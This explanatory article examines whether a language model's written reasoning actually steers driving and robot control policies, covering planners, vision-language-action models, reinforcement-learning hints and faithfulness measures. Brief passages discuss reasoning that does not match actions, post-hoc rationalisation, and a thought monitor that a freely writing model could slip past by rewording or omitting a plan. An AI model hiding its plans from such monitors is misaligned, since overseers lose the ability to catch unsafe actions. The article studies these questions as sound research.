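# Can a language model's written reasoning be trusted to steer a control policy?

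## What does it mean for written reasoning to steer a control policy?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often have the model write intermediate steps before its answer, because this improves the answer on many problems. These steps are called its reasoning text, or chain of thought. A vision-language model works the same way but also takes images as input. The reasoning usually leads to more text, such as a sum or a line of code. Some robotics and self-driving groups instead have it lead to a movement, such as a steering angle, a path for the next few seconds or a gripper motion.

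A policy is a rule or trained network that chooses a system's movements based on what the system observes. Engineers write some policies by hand, such as rule-based planners, which compute a trajectory from a goal, constraints and costs. One common planner, model predictive control (MPC), uses new measurements at every time step to search for the short sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, then carries out only the first action.

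Other policies come from training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a network that already has general abilities and train it further to imitate recordings of people driving or operating a robot arm. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, a scoring rule gives each outcome a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving models that write reasoning are usually trained by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning, often to reduce trajectory error.

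Suppose a car nears a crosswalk while a person stands at the kerb, facing the road. The model writes, "A pedestrian is about to cross. Slow down and yield." Whether the car brakes depends on what the engineers have connected to that text.

### Why put text before the action

People can read a driving model's written reasoning before the car moves. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) gives the example of an agent that writes that it plans to run a red light to get a passenger to the store faster. A person or a monitoring program could stop the agent before it ran the light. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's driving model, lists safety cross-checks at run time among the benefits of reasoning in text.

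Written reasoning also helps people find and correct a robot's mistakes. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm write its reasoning before every movement. In one failed trial, the arm reached for a hammer instead of the screwdriver it was told to pick up, probably because the model had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver in its written reasoning. In a separate test, an operator could interrupt with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT then rewrote the reasoning to match, and the robot continued from the corrected version. Other robot models use predicted images or internal vectors as their intermediate step. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that text is the only one of these forms a person can read or rewrite.

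Words describe motion poorly. "A pedestrian is about to cross" gives no distance, speed or braking curve. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that language's main advantage is that people can inspect it, and its main weakness is that it is only loosely coupled to action.

Written reasoning can steer a control policy only if it is written before the action and reaches the component that produces the action. Many driving systems contain language that does not steer. The review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates language used for training, language used for planning during the drive, and language that explains an action afterwards. A caption that a model writes after the car has started braking may be accurate, but it plays no part in the braking.

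### Three routes from text to action

The most traditional-looking route uses a rule-based planner. Code parses the text into commands, and the planner carries them out. In *LanguageMPC* (2023), by Sha, Mu and colleagues, the language model GPT-3.5 reads a description of the traffic and chooses which other vehicles matter, what range of acceleration and steering to aim for, and how heavily the controller should weigh factors such as smoothness and safety. Software turns these choices into numbers in the cost function of an MPC controller. At the crosswalk, "slow down and yield" would become a target deceleration and a large penalty for departing from it. The language model is slow, so it runs once every few seconds, and the controller handles the driving in between.

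In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call short decisions such as "stop" or "change lane" meta-actions. They warn that ambiguity in a command carries over into the planner and can make the plan less safe.

On the second route, the text becomes an extra input, or hint, to a separate policy that has to learn how to turn words into movement. Hu and Clune built a small version in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, doors and coloured objects. One network writes a thought such as "open red door to explore". A second network takes that thought, the mission and the history of observations, and picks a move such as turning left, going forward or picking up an object. They trained the two together on a million synthetic demonstrations, so the second network had practice with the kind of text it would later receive. A policy that gets its hints from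 an off-the-shelf language model may have had no such practice. In driving, Hu and colleagues describe a comparable system called Senna, in which a vision-language model writes a decision in plain language and a separate planning network converts it into a trajectory. Researchers have studied policies trained separately on a language model's reasoning much less than the other designs, and most of the direct evidence comes from the third route.

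A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single model that takes in images and an instruction, may write reasoning, and then outputs an action. Its action decoder produces the motor commands or the trajectory. Zawalski and colleagues built theirs on an existing robot model that expresses each movement as seven tokens, with every dimension of the motion divided into 256 bins. Their version writes its reasoning before those tokens, which raises the count from 7 to about 350 per step. *Alpamayo-R1* takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes its reasoning, and then outputs a trajectory of 64 points at ten per second, which a dedicated decoder turns into smooth, drivable motion. Each part of this sequence depends on all the parts before it.

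### What the notation does and does not guarantee

Write $o$ for the observation (camera images, the car's speed), $z$ for the reasoning text and $a$ for the action. A policy that writes and then acts has the joint probability

$$p(z, a \mid o) = p(z \mid o)\; p(a \mid o, z).$$

Foutter and colleagues define their driving policies as the probability of the text given the scene, multiplied by the probability of the action given the scene and the text. This formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two random quantities, even if neither influences the other. It therefore does not show that the action follows from the reasoning.

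The decoder in the second factor receives the camera images in $o$ as well as the text $z$, so it can produce a sensible action from the images alone. If $p(a \mid o, z)$ is the same for every $z$, the formula still holds, but the text has no effect on the action.

Written reasoning steers a control policy when changing the text alone changes how the policy acts. For example, two policies might receive the same images from the crosswalk. Policy A brakes with probability 0.9 whether the text says "a pedestrian is about to cross" or "the road is clear". Policy B brakes with probability 0.9 after the first text and 0.2 after the second, so the text steers B but not A. On ordinary drives the two could still look alike, because the same images that lead a model to write about a pedestrian also lead it to brake. Zawalski and colleagues admit that their model could write one plan and carry out another,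 and add that in practice the text often correlated strongly with the movement. Both A and B would show that correlation. The researchers' trials with corrected text are better evidence, because they changed the text directly. An intervention is a test that changes the text or the image, holds everything else fixed and measures how the action changes.

Ordinary training does not settle the matter. In *Do What You Say* (2025), the training objective for a reasoning VLA is a weighted sum of two errors, one for the text and one for the action:

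$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{reason}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}.$$

Hu and Clune's objective has the same two parts, and neither penalizes actions that don't depend on the text. Where the images are enough to predict what the human driver did, the decoder can reach a low action error without using $z$.

Engineers could cut the decoder off from the images so that the action depended on the text alone. The text would then have to include everything needed to control the brakes, such as the 22 metres to the crosswalk and the speed of the car behind, and "Slow down and yield" includes neither. Designers therefore have a good reason to keep $o$ as an input, but this makes it possible for the decoder to bypass the text.

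The formula also applies to a rule-based planner, which has its own measurements too, but the planner's code shows how it uses $z$. In LanguageMPC, one set of weights determines how strongly the controller follows the language model's suggested action, and another determines how strongly it follows the reference path. A trained decoder's code doesn't show how it uses $z$, so someone has to measure the effect.

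Trinh and colleagues observe that rewriting the reasoning corrects a robot only if the robot's actions depend on the content of the text, and that such a robot is equally vulnerable to wrong text. Editing policy A's reasoning doesn't change its actions, because they don't depend on it.

### Five properties that come apart

"Good reasoning" can mean several things in this setting, and a system can have one without the next.

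- Text is clear if it picks out a definite command. *Alpamayo-R1* quotes a typical failure from earlier driving datasets: "the ego vehicle should be cautious and watch out for ..." (the ego vehicle is the car that the model drives). That may be perfectly true, and it gives a planner no speed, no gap and no place to stop.
- Text is grounded if its claims about the scene are true.
- Text and action are consistent if they agree, whether or not one caused the other.
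- Text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action.
- Text is useful if the action is better than it would have been without it.

Clarity depends on the text and whatever has to parse it. The other four are easier to confuse, and the crosswalk shows how they differ.

Text can be grounded without being consistent with the action. For example, a model can correctly report a pedestrian and write that the car should yield, while the car keeps its speed. Foutter and colleagues produced a similar case by using an image generator to add a cyclist to a real driving scene. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in the NVIDIA family, mentioned the hazard and wrote a plan to yield, but steered without slowing down. A second model, which the group had trained for low trajectory error, wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

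Text can be consistent with a car's action without being faithful to its cause. For example, a model might write about a pedestrian as the car brakes, when the decoder was responding to the brake lights of a van ahead. Deleting the sentence would not change how hard the car brakes. Tang and colleagues call this risk post-hoc rationalisation.

Written reasoning can be faithful to the cause of an action without being grounded in the scene. Suppose a driving model mistakes a figure on a bus-stop advertisement for a pedestrian and writes that a person is about to cross. The car stops abruptly in moving traffic because of that sentence. The sentence accurately explains why the car stopped, but it is false, and the car would have done better without it.

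Text can also be useful without being grounded. Suppose a cyclist is about to cross, the model writes "pedestrian", and the car slows in time when it would otherwise have kept going. The error might not matter to a passenger, but it would matter if the planner used different safety distances for cyclists and pedestrians.

The literature does not always distinguish these terms. *Do What You Say* calls a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions an "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap", though this is a failure of consistency. Tang and colleagues use action-faithfulness to mean that the action relies on the text. Foutter and colleagues call useful reasoning "functional", and stress that it can be functional without being faithful. A result about "faithfulness" may therefore concern any of several measurements.

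### How researchers score the action

For driving, the commonest scores compare the model's planned path with the path a human driver actually took. If the plan has $T$ points, $a_k$ is the $k$-th of them and $a_k^\star$ is the matching point on the human's path, the average displacement error is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert a_k - a_k^\star \rVert_2,$$

the mean distance in metres between matching points. The final displacement error (FDE) is the last distance alone, $\lVert a_T - a_T^\star \rVert_2$. A plan that is off by 0.5, 1 and 3 metres at its three points has an ADE of 1.5 metres and an FDE of 3 metres.

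Errors grow with time, so an ADE means little without its time horizon. Hu and colleagues collected results for the driving model AutoVLA on one Waymo benchmark, where its ADE was 1.35 metres over three seconds and 2.96 metres over five.

Displacement also doesn't measure danger. A car that stops three metres earlier than the human did has the same FDE as one that stops three metres later, on the crosswalk. Tang and colleagues note that these scores penalise safe alternatives merely for differing from what the human did. The scores are also usually open-loop, meaning that nobody executes the plan and the model never has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. Closed-loop tests run the policy in a simulator or on a real machine, where each action changes what the cameras show next.

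Robot studies mostly report the task success rate, the share of trials in which the system completes the task. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 real-world trials for each policy. Hu and Clune counted a trial as a success only if the agent finished every task in its mission. The measure is easy to interpret but rather coarse, because an arm that drops the cup at the last moment gets the same zero as one that never moves.

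None of these formulas contains $z$, so a model that writes reasoning can have a low ADE even if the reasoning has no effect on its driving. To show that the text is useful, researchers have to compare the policy with a version that lacks the text and is otherwise as similar as they can make it. To show that the text is faithful, they need interventions. To find out whether the text makes the policy more certain, they need a measure of uncertainty such as entropy.

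## How does a rule-based planner use the text, and where is the text ambiguous?

Before a rule-based planner can act on "slow down and yield", software must extract the decision from the text and convert it into parameters or constraints, such as a target speed or a braking limit. The planner then searches for a trajectory that satisfies them, and in some designs it reports back when it can't find one.

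With $z$ for the text and $o$ for the observation, as before, the steps are

$$d = \text{extract}(z), \qquad \theta = \text{map}(d, o), \qquad \tau^\star = \arg\min_{\tau \in F(o,\theta)} C(\tau;\, o, \theta).$$

Here $d$ is the decision, $\theta$ holds the parameters, $F(o,\theta)$ is the set of trajectories that obey the constraints, and $C$ is the cost. If $F$ is empty, the planner fails. The text affects the trajectory only through $d$, so an engineer can trace exactly how a different decision would change the drive. The hard steps are extraction and mapping, which must turn ordinary language into one definite command.

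### From LanguageMPC to current designs

In LanguageMPC, the 2023 design described earlier, Sha and colleagues wrote the pull of the language model's suggestion as one term in the controller's cost function:

$$(A - \hat{A})^{\top} W_s\, (A - \hat{A}).$$

$A$ is the acceleration and steering that the controller is evaluating, $\hat{A}$ is the suggestion, and $W_s$ sets the penalty for departing from it. Language models are poor with exact numbers, so GPT-3.5 chooses an interval and the software takes the midpoint. For example, "2 to 3 m/s² of braking" would become 2.5 m/s². The weights come from a pool that the engineers fixed in advance. A separate safety term for keeping distance from other vehicles can still outweigh the suggestion.

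Sha and colleagues compared LanguageMPC with the same controller using fixed weights, on 25 difficult simulated scenes of each of five kinds. At intersections without traffic lights, LanguageMPC had no collisions and one failure to arrive, while the fixed-weight controller had two collisions and four failures to arrive. The language model made the car more cautious, and the average trip took 42.2 seconds instead of 30.7. At roundabouts, it reduced a combined penalty for delay and unsafe driving only slightly, from 112.7 to 110.3.

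Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, used the decision as a hard constraint instead. On a simulated three-lane highway, GPT-4 reads a description of the traffic and names a lane, and the MPC controller must find a trajectory within that lane that avoids the other cars' predicted positions. Fixing the lane also makes the controller's problem easier to solve. Without the language model, the controller had to choose a lane and a continuous motion together, and it often found no solution.

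If the controller finds a trajectory for the lane GPT-4 chose, the software sends GPT-4 a message that the lane passed the check. Otherwise GPT-4 has to choose again, and if no choice works, the car stays in its current lane and brakes. Wang and colleagues saw no collisions in five runs, while an earlier language-model driver with a cruder safety rule crashed in four of five. The test was small, and the emergency braking doesn't account for the car behind.

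In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the language model on the vehicle itself, a one-tenth-scale car. The model compares two seconds of speed and position data with an instruction such as "Drive normally!" and, if the car isn't complying, writes a correction. Another call to the model turns the correction into values for named MPC parameters. The prompt gives a range for each parameter (top speed, for example, must be between −1 and 10 m/s, with negative values meaning reverse) and forbids inventing new names. The better of their two small models took about 5.5 seconds per answer on the car's own computer.

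A more recent system adds a path search between the language model and the controller. In *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model fills in a form with separate fields for its reasoning, driving plan and driving style. The plan is a short sequence of the words "left", "right" and "keep". The search algorithm A* then looks for the path across a grid with the lowest total penalty. It reduces the penalty for steps that carry out the current word, adds a small penalty for steps that delay or repeat it, and adds a large penalty for steps that contradict it. The MPC controller follows the resulting path.

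Chen and colleagues chose penalties over hard constraints because, under hard constraints, a mistaken word could lead the search into a dead end. In simulation, the system cut sideways deviation by up to 45% and completion time by over 12% compared with two MPC baselines. No single set of penalties worked in every scene, so a language model also adjusts them based on the planner's results. The meaning of "left" in this system therefore depends partly on how the penalties are tuned.

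### What "slow down" leaves open

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the crosswalk is 20 metres ahead. If the car brakes steadily from speed $v_0$ to speed $v$ over a distance $D$, the deceleration is

$$b = \frac{v_0^2 - v^2}{2D}.$$

At least three readings of "slow down" are reasonable:

| Speed at the crosswalk | Braking needed | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0.9 m/s² | 2.2 s |
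| 5 m/s | 1.9 m/s² | 2.7 s |
| 0 m/s (a stop) | 2.5 m/s² | 4.0 s |

Each of these actions is consistent with the sentence, but only stopping protects a pedestrian who steps out and stays in the road. The word "yield" reduces the ambiguity a little, since it suggests that the car should be ready to stop, but it doesn't specify whether the car should stop for someone still standing at the kerb.

The sentence also doesn't specify when to brake. If the car waits one second, it has 10 metres left and needs 5 m/s² to stop. LanguageMPC took about 2.5 seconds on average to reach a decision, and in that time this car would travel 25 metres and pass the crosswalk. LanguageMPC cut the delay to under 1.5 seconds in emergencies by skipping part of the reasoning. A 1.5-second delay would still leave only 5 metres, and stopping would then take 10 m/s², roughly the limit for tyres on a dry road. Until the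 decision arrives, the pedestrian depends on the controller's own safety term.

A command can also be unclear about which object it refers to. "Yield to the pedestrian" doesn't specify which one if two are waiting on opposite sides. *Vision and Language* (2026) gives a passenger's "right here" and "over there" as examples of phrases that are clear to a person but ambiguous to a model. LanguageMPC avoids this problem by labeling every vehicle, so GPT-3.5 can refer to "vehicle_17". The simulator supplies those labels without error, but on a real road the perception system would have to keep each label on the right car.

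Words for direction need a frame of reference. "Move left" could mean the car's left or the left of a pedestrian facing it, and on a bend it could mean left of the car's heading or towards the left edge of the road. Chen and colleagues convert every object's position into a distance and an angle from the car before the language model sees it. Baumann and colleagues describe position by the car's distance along the track and its sideways distance from a reference line. These conventions fix the frame of reference for text that follows them, but a passenger doesn't know about them.

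Free reasoning is more ambiguous than a short command because it also discusses options that the model rejects or postpones. In one LanguageMPC example, GPT-3.5 wrote that the rules forbid overtaking in an intersection, so the car should follow the vehicle ahead and overtake it afterwards. A program that searched this text for a manoeuvre would find overtaking mentioned twice, although the model had chosen to follow for the next few seconds.

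Whoever writes the mapping may have to interpret even a short phrase. To score an existing driving model called SimLingo, *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) sorts the phrases in the model's commentary into four speed decisions. It puts "do not accelerate" under keeping the same speed, but a car that is braking isn't accelerating either.

*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave a driving model instructions written from a passenger's point of view and attributed differences in the model's trajectories to the phrasing, clarity and grounding of the instructions.

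### Remedies and what they lose

The simplest remedy for ambiguity is a small fixed vocabulary. In *ReAL-AD* (2025), a vision-language model must give a command in each of four categories: direction, emergency, lane and speed. Pattern-matching code extracts the commands, and a lookup table converts each one to a one-hot vector. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces every passenger request to "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop". The system reads the reduced request back to the passenger and acts only after they confirm it.

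Confirming a request catches misunderstandings, but it can't recover details that the vocabulary has no words for. If a passenger asks the car to pull over just past the pharmacy, the request may be reduced to "stop", without the location. At the crosswalk, "drive more carefully" covers every level of braking in the table short of a stop.

A fixed list of answers can also save time. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) uses a model that computes a probability for each answer on a list in parallel, which takes about 0.13 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 1.3 metres in that time, compared with 25 metres in the time LanguageMPC takes. But the model doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so a person has less to inspect.

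Engineers can instead keep the vague words and define them. Baumann and colleagues add hints to the prompt, for example that normal driving means 5 to 7 m/s and that a wall closer than 0.4 metres is close. With the hints, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether the car was following an instruction rose from 82% to 92%. But every step has to apply the definitions. In one trial the model told the car to "resume normal driving" after a crash, without giving a speed, and the next call set both the minimum and the maximum speed to 1.5 m/s. The researchers counted this as a correct recovery, and it may well be the better speed after a crash, but it is below the 5 to 7 m/s defined as normal in the hints.

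A planner has to decide how much weight to give a command as well as what it means. *Vision and Language* warns that a planner which gives too much weight to "stop" or "wait" may hesitate or freeze when it is safe to proceed, and suggests treating instructions as soft constraints that still have to satisfy the traffic rules. The planner can then recover from a bad command, at the risk of overriding a good one.

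Feasibility feedback, as in Wang and colleagues' lane design, catches commands that the car can't safely carry out, but it can't be used to choose among the rest. An ordinary car can manage all three braking rates in the table, so MPC would accept any of them. Similarly, a lane can have plenty of room and still lead to the wrong exit.

### Translating text into a formal planning language

A more ambitious remedy is to have the language model write in a language with exact meanings. The usual choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a task as a set of objects, facts, possible actions and a goal. A classical planner then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and this plan is correct if the description is correct. When a description doesn't parse or the planner can't solve it, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial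 Observability*) return the error to the model for revision.

A PDDL description can parse and have a solution but still describe the wrong task. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on translating descriptions of small puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, and checked whether each translation was equivalent to a reference. The translations parsed in 96.1% of cases and had a solution in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the task in the text.

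Newer models do far better on a narrower task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a description of the domain and asked them to translate only the goal. Each model correctly translated 92% to 96% of 90 goals, most of which were for video games. Only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax.

A syntax check can't find most of the remaining errors. Balyo and colleagues included 45 goals that could not be properly translated into PDDL, and the right answer was to say so. One had a time limit (eliminate two opponents within ten seconds), and another asked for five "tanks" in a game with several kinds of tank. The six models wrote a PDDL goal anyway in 18 of 270 attempts, and a planner would have carried out some of those goals without reporting an error.

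Classical PDDL also can't express that something is probable. Huang and colleagues told some of their models to fill in what they couldn't see, and gave them statistics about a simulated building, such as that one room is directly east of another 86% of the time. The models wrote these statistics into the PDDL almost as if they were facts. The instruction to fill the gaps must explain part of this, but the format left little choice, since a classical description either lists a connection or doesn't. "A pedestrian is probably about to cross" would have to be written as a certainty or left out. Classical planning also assumes that only the agent's own actions change the world, which is false when there are pedestrians, who can move whether or not the car acts.

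### Binding a trained planner to a decision

Hand-written planners follow a definite command because they are programmed to. *Commit2Drive*, from November 2026, tries to get a trained trajectory network to do the same. The system's language part outputs a commitment, made up of a decision (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target value. The value is a distance for a stop and a final speed for the other decisions, so "slow to 8 m/s" and "slow to 5 m/s" are different commitments. A learned table converts the commitment into a code, which the trajectory network receives along with its own reading of the scene.

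Supplying the code doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, and the same is true of reasoning text. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any planner trained on recordings with one trajectory per scene, there is another planner that ignores the command and has exactly the same training error.

They created alternative trajectories for each recorded scene by keeping the path but changing the speed along it, so the same scene came with one trajectory for stopping, another for slowing, and so on. They left out any that would hit another road user or break one of their traffic rules. During training, the network can then determine which trajectory to produce only from the command. Without these alternatives, the share of frames in which the plan contradicted the decision rose from 2% to 25%.

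A fixed rule checks whether the planned trajectory matches the stated decision. It classifies the three-second trajectory as a stop if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s, as slowing or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and as keeping speed otherwise. On ten simulated routes, the plan contradicted the stated decision in 1.8% of frames for *Commit2Drive* and 80.1% for MindDrive, the earlier model that supplied the starting point for the trajectory network. In one MindDrive run, the stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but the planned trajectory accelerated and the car hit a pedestrian.

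Zhang and colleagues also forced a different decision and recomputed the trajectory for the same frame. *Commit2Drive*'s trajectory followed the forced decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive's. This is good evidence that the decision steers the plan in *Commit2Drive*.

The effect on driving was smaller. *Commit2Drive* completed 55.9% of 220 simulated routes, while MindDrive completed 46.6% on the same computer. But MindDrive's developers had reported 55.1%, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call the margin small.

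Training encourages the agreement, but nothing enforces it during the drive. The 1.8% figure comes from comparing only the four decisions, so a plan that ends at 8 m/s would count as agreeing with a commitment to slow to 5 m/s. The three-second window can also turn a "stop" into a "slow". Steady braking to a halt at the crosswalk takes four seconds, so the car would still be moving at about 3 m/s near the end of the window, which would count as "slow" under the rule.

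The largest gap is between what the car plans and how it then drives. Over the same ten routes, the car's actual motion disagreed with the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The car replans continually, so a stated decision can be replaced a moment later.

### What a valid command leaves unproven

A planner that follows its commands will also follow bad ones. Zhang and colleagues looked at recorded drives where MindDrive's stated decision conflicted with its planned trajectory, and found that the decision was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the trajectory in 13%. Forcing the trajectory to match those decisions would have made the driving worse, which is why *Commit2Drive* needed better decisions as well as a tighter link between decision and trajectory. Baumann and colleagues saw the same problem with MPC parameters. When they asked a small model without hints to make the car less jerky,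 it supplied values that the controller could use but that raised the car's typical acceleration from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s².

A valid command is also weak evidence that the reasoning written above it is sound. In Baumann and colleagues' crash trial, the model wrote that the car's sideways speed was high, although it was about 0.09 m/s and the threshold in the hints was 0.5. The model still correctly decided to reverse away from the wall, and the researchers noted that the error had not changed the decision.

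Chen and colleagues' path search uses only the plan field of the model's structured output, so replacing the reasoning field with unrelated text would produce the same path if the plan stayed the same. *Commit2Drive* can also take its decisions from hand-written traffic-light and collision rules without retraining, and the trajectory network handles them in the same way. The planner's code can show that the command produced the trajectory, but testing whether the reasoning produced the command requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the model then gives a different command.

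## How does a reinforcement-learning policy use the text, and what happens when the text is wrong?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has to learn from rewards how useful a text hint is, and it may learn to ignore the hint. A rule-based planner, by contrast, handles a command the way its code specifies.

Engineers connect a language model to a separate policy in three main ways. The simplest adds the model's output to the observation, so the policy becomes $p(a \mid o, h)$, where $h$ is a hint such as "turn left". The second uses the model's preferred actions as a prior, a starting guess that pulls the policy towards those actions unless the rewards outweigh it. The third conditions the policy on a written thought $z$, giving $p(a \mid o, z)$, as in Hu and Clune's grid-world agent.

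Most systems give the policy a short hint instead of the full reasoning. In *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (2024), the language model reasons step by step about the traffic, but a program extracts the recommended action and discards the rest. *HCRMP* (Chen, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compresses a language model's interpretation of a driving scene into four numbers for the road situation and nine for the positions of important vehicles.

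An exception is the design in *Ask More, Know Better* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2023), in which one policy learns which questions to put to the language model and a second learns to interpret the chain of thought it returns. A policy network takes numbers as input, so the text has to be converted first. *LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion* (2025) averages a language model's vectors for all the tokens, and a small trained network turns that average into an input for the policy. The text there is a task description, but the method would work for reasoning too. Averaging might obscure a short, decisive word such as "not".

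This limits what most of the experiments can show. Such a policy never receives the reasoning, just like a planner that reads only the final command. If the policy drives better with the suggestions, they are probably useful, but we can infer little about the reasoning from that improvement.

### Correct reasoning can end in the wrong suggestion

The suggestion may not even match the reasoning. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a set of buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses in which to collect as much as possible. A standard solution, the upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB), gives button $i$ the score

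$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is its average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely tried. An untried button has an unlimited bonus, so UCB tries every button before it settles on any.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. The written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. Even then, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (64% in the paper's introduction). When the action differed from the calculation, a system that passed on only the action would have sent the wrong button to the policy, while a person reading the reasoning would have found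 no error.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning. After training, the 2B version tried about 12% more of the available buttons. They didn't train the 27B version, so this doesn't show how far training would close the gap they measured in it. Today's models are also much stronger than Gemma 2, and the gap may be a different size in them.

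### Training a policy on thoughts

Hu and Clune got their demonstrations from a hand-coded solver for the BabyAI grid world. They translated the solver's internal state into sentences, so each thought came from the same plan as the action recorded next to it. To imitate messier human data, they inserted a random thought and a few random actions after each step with 1% probability.

The resulting agent learned faster than one trained on the actions alone and finished with a higher success rate. It also beat a network of nearly the same design and size that had an internal "thought" vector but wasn't trained to imitate thoughts, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. Its lead over the action-only agent grew as the test mazes became longer and the missions more complicated than those in training.

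The researchers also measured how often the agent stated an action in its thoughts before taking it. They counted every non-navigation action, such as picking up a key or opening a door. The agent did this almost every time, even in mazes unlike the training ones. This measures consistency, but a network whose actions didn't depend on its thoughts could score just as well if the parts producing thoughts and actions had learned the same plan from the same demonstrations.

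Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the thoughts steer the agent. When they replaced the agent's own thoughts with the solver's, the agent succeeded almost every time, even in the hardest mazes. The action network was the same and received the same kind of observations, so the new thoughts must have changed what it did.

They also tested whether a program could prevent unsafe behaviour by checking the agent's written thoughts. In three separate tests, they declared it unsafe to touch anything red, to pick up a ball, or to pick up the object the mission asked for. The program halted the agent whenever a thought contained such a plan, which removed almost all the unsafe behaviour without any retraining. These plans were easy to detect because the thoughts followed fixed rules, so a plan to pick up a ball always looked much the same. A language model writing freely could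 describe the same plan in words the program doesn't check for, or leave it out.

An early version of the agent failed because its action network had received only correct thoughts from the dataset during training, a technique called teacher forcing. In testing, the network had to rely on the agent's own thoughts, which were sometimes wrong, and the agent went back and forth between bad plans without trying anything new. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts partway through training produced too much nonsense. Gradually lowering the share of dataset thoughts from 100% to zero worked because it let the agent practise recovering from its own mistakes.

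### Hints that the policy is free to ignore

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, let the policy decide what to do with a hint. Every few steps, a language model receives a text map of a BabyAI room, the agent's recent actions and the mission. It writes its reasoning, an action and a subgoal, and the software passes the action on as a number. The policy's observation becomes

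$$o' = \{o,\; h,\; h_{\text{avail}}\},$$

where $h_{\text{avail}}$ is 1 if a hint has just arrived and 0 otherwise. When there is no hint, $h$ takes a neutral value. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

They compared the language model's hints with no hints and with perfect hints from BabyAI's own planner:

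| Task | No hints | Language-model hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

These success rates are for hints every five steps. On the hardest task, the language model's hints improved success about half as much as perfect hints did. The gain was fragile, though. Success was only 18.9% with hints every ten steps, and 20.4% when the policy also received the text of the mission. On the easiest task, the hints made no difference to the final result, but with them the policy reached 50% success after 120,000 frames instead of 1.08 million.

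Jain and Grossmann checked 30 hints by hand, and 73% of them matched the best action. They write that the policy learns to follow good hints and ignore bad ones, but they did not test this separately, for example by deliberately giving it wrong hints. The flag shows only that a hint has arrived, so the policy can reject a bad hint only if its own observations of the room show that the hint is bad. Otherwise, it can only learn to follow or ignore hints in general.

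In *HCRMP*, Chen, Leng and colleagues similarly argue that a driving policy can learn to compensate for a language model's errors if it treats the model's output as a hint. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered driving questions without hallucinating only 57.95% of the time. In one dangerous simulated scenario with medium traffic, their full system crashed in 31% of runs, compared with 60% without the hint vectors. The hints therefore helped on balance, but showing that the policy discounted the false ones would require comparing runs with true hints to runs with false ones.

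### How much weight to give the advice

A prior gives engineers explicit control over the language model's influence. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, have the policy maximise its expected value minus a penalty for departing from the language model's choices:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, Q(o,a) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{LLM}}\big).$$

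$Q(o,a)$ is the estimated future reward of an action, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid o)\; e^{Q(o,a)/\lambda}.$$

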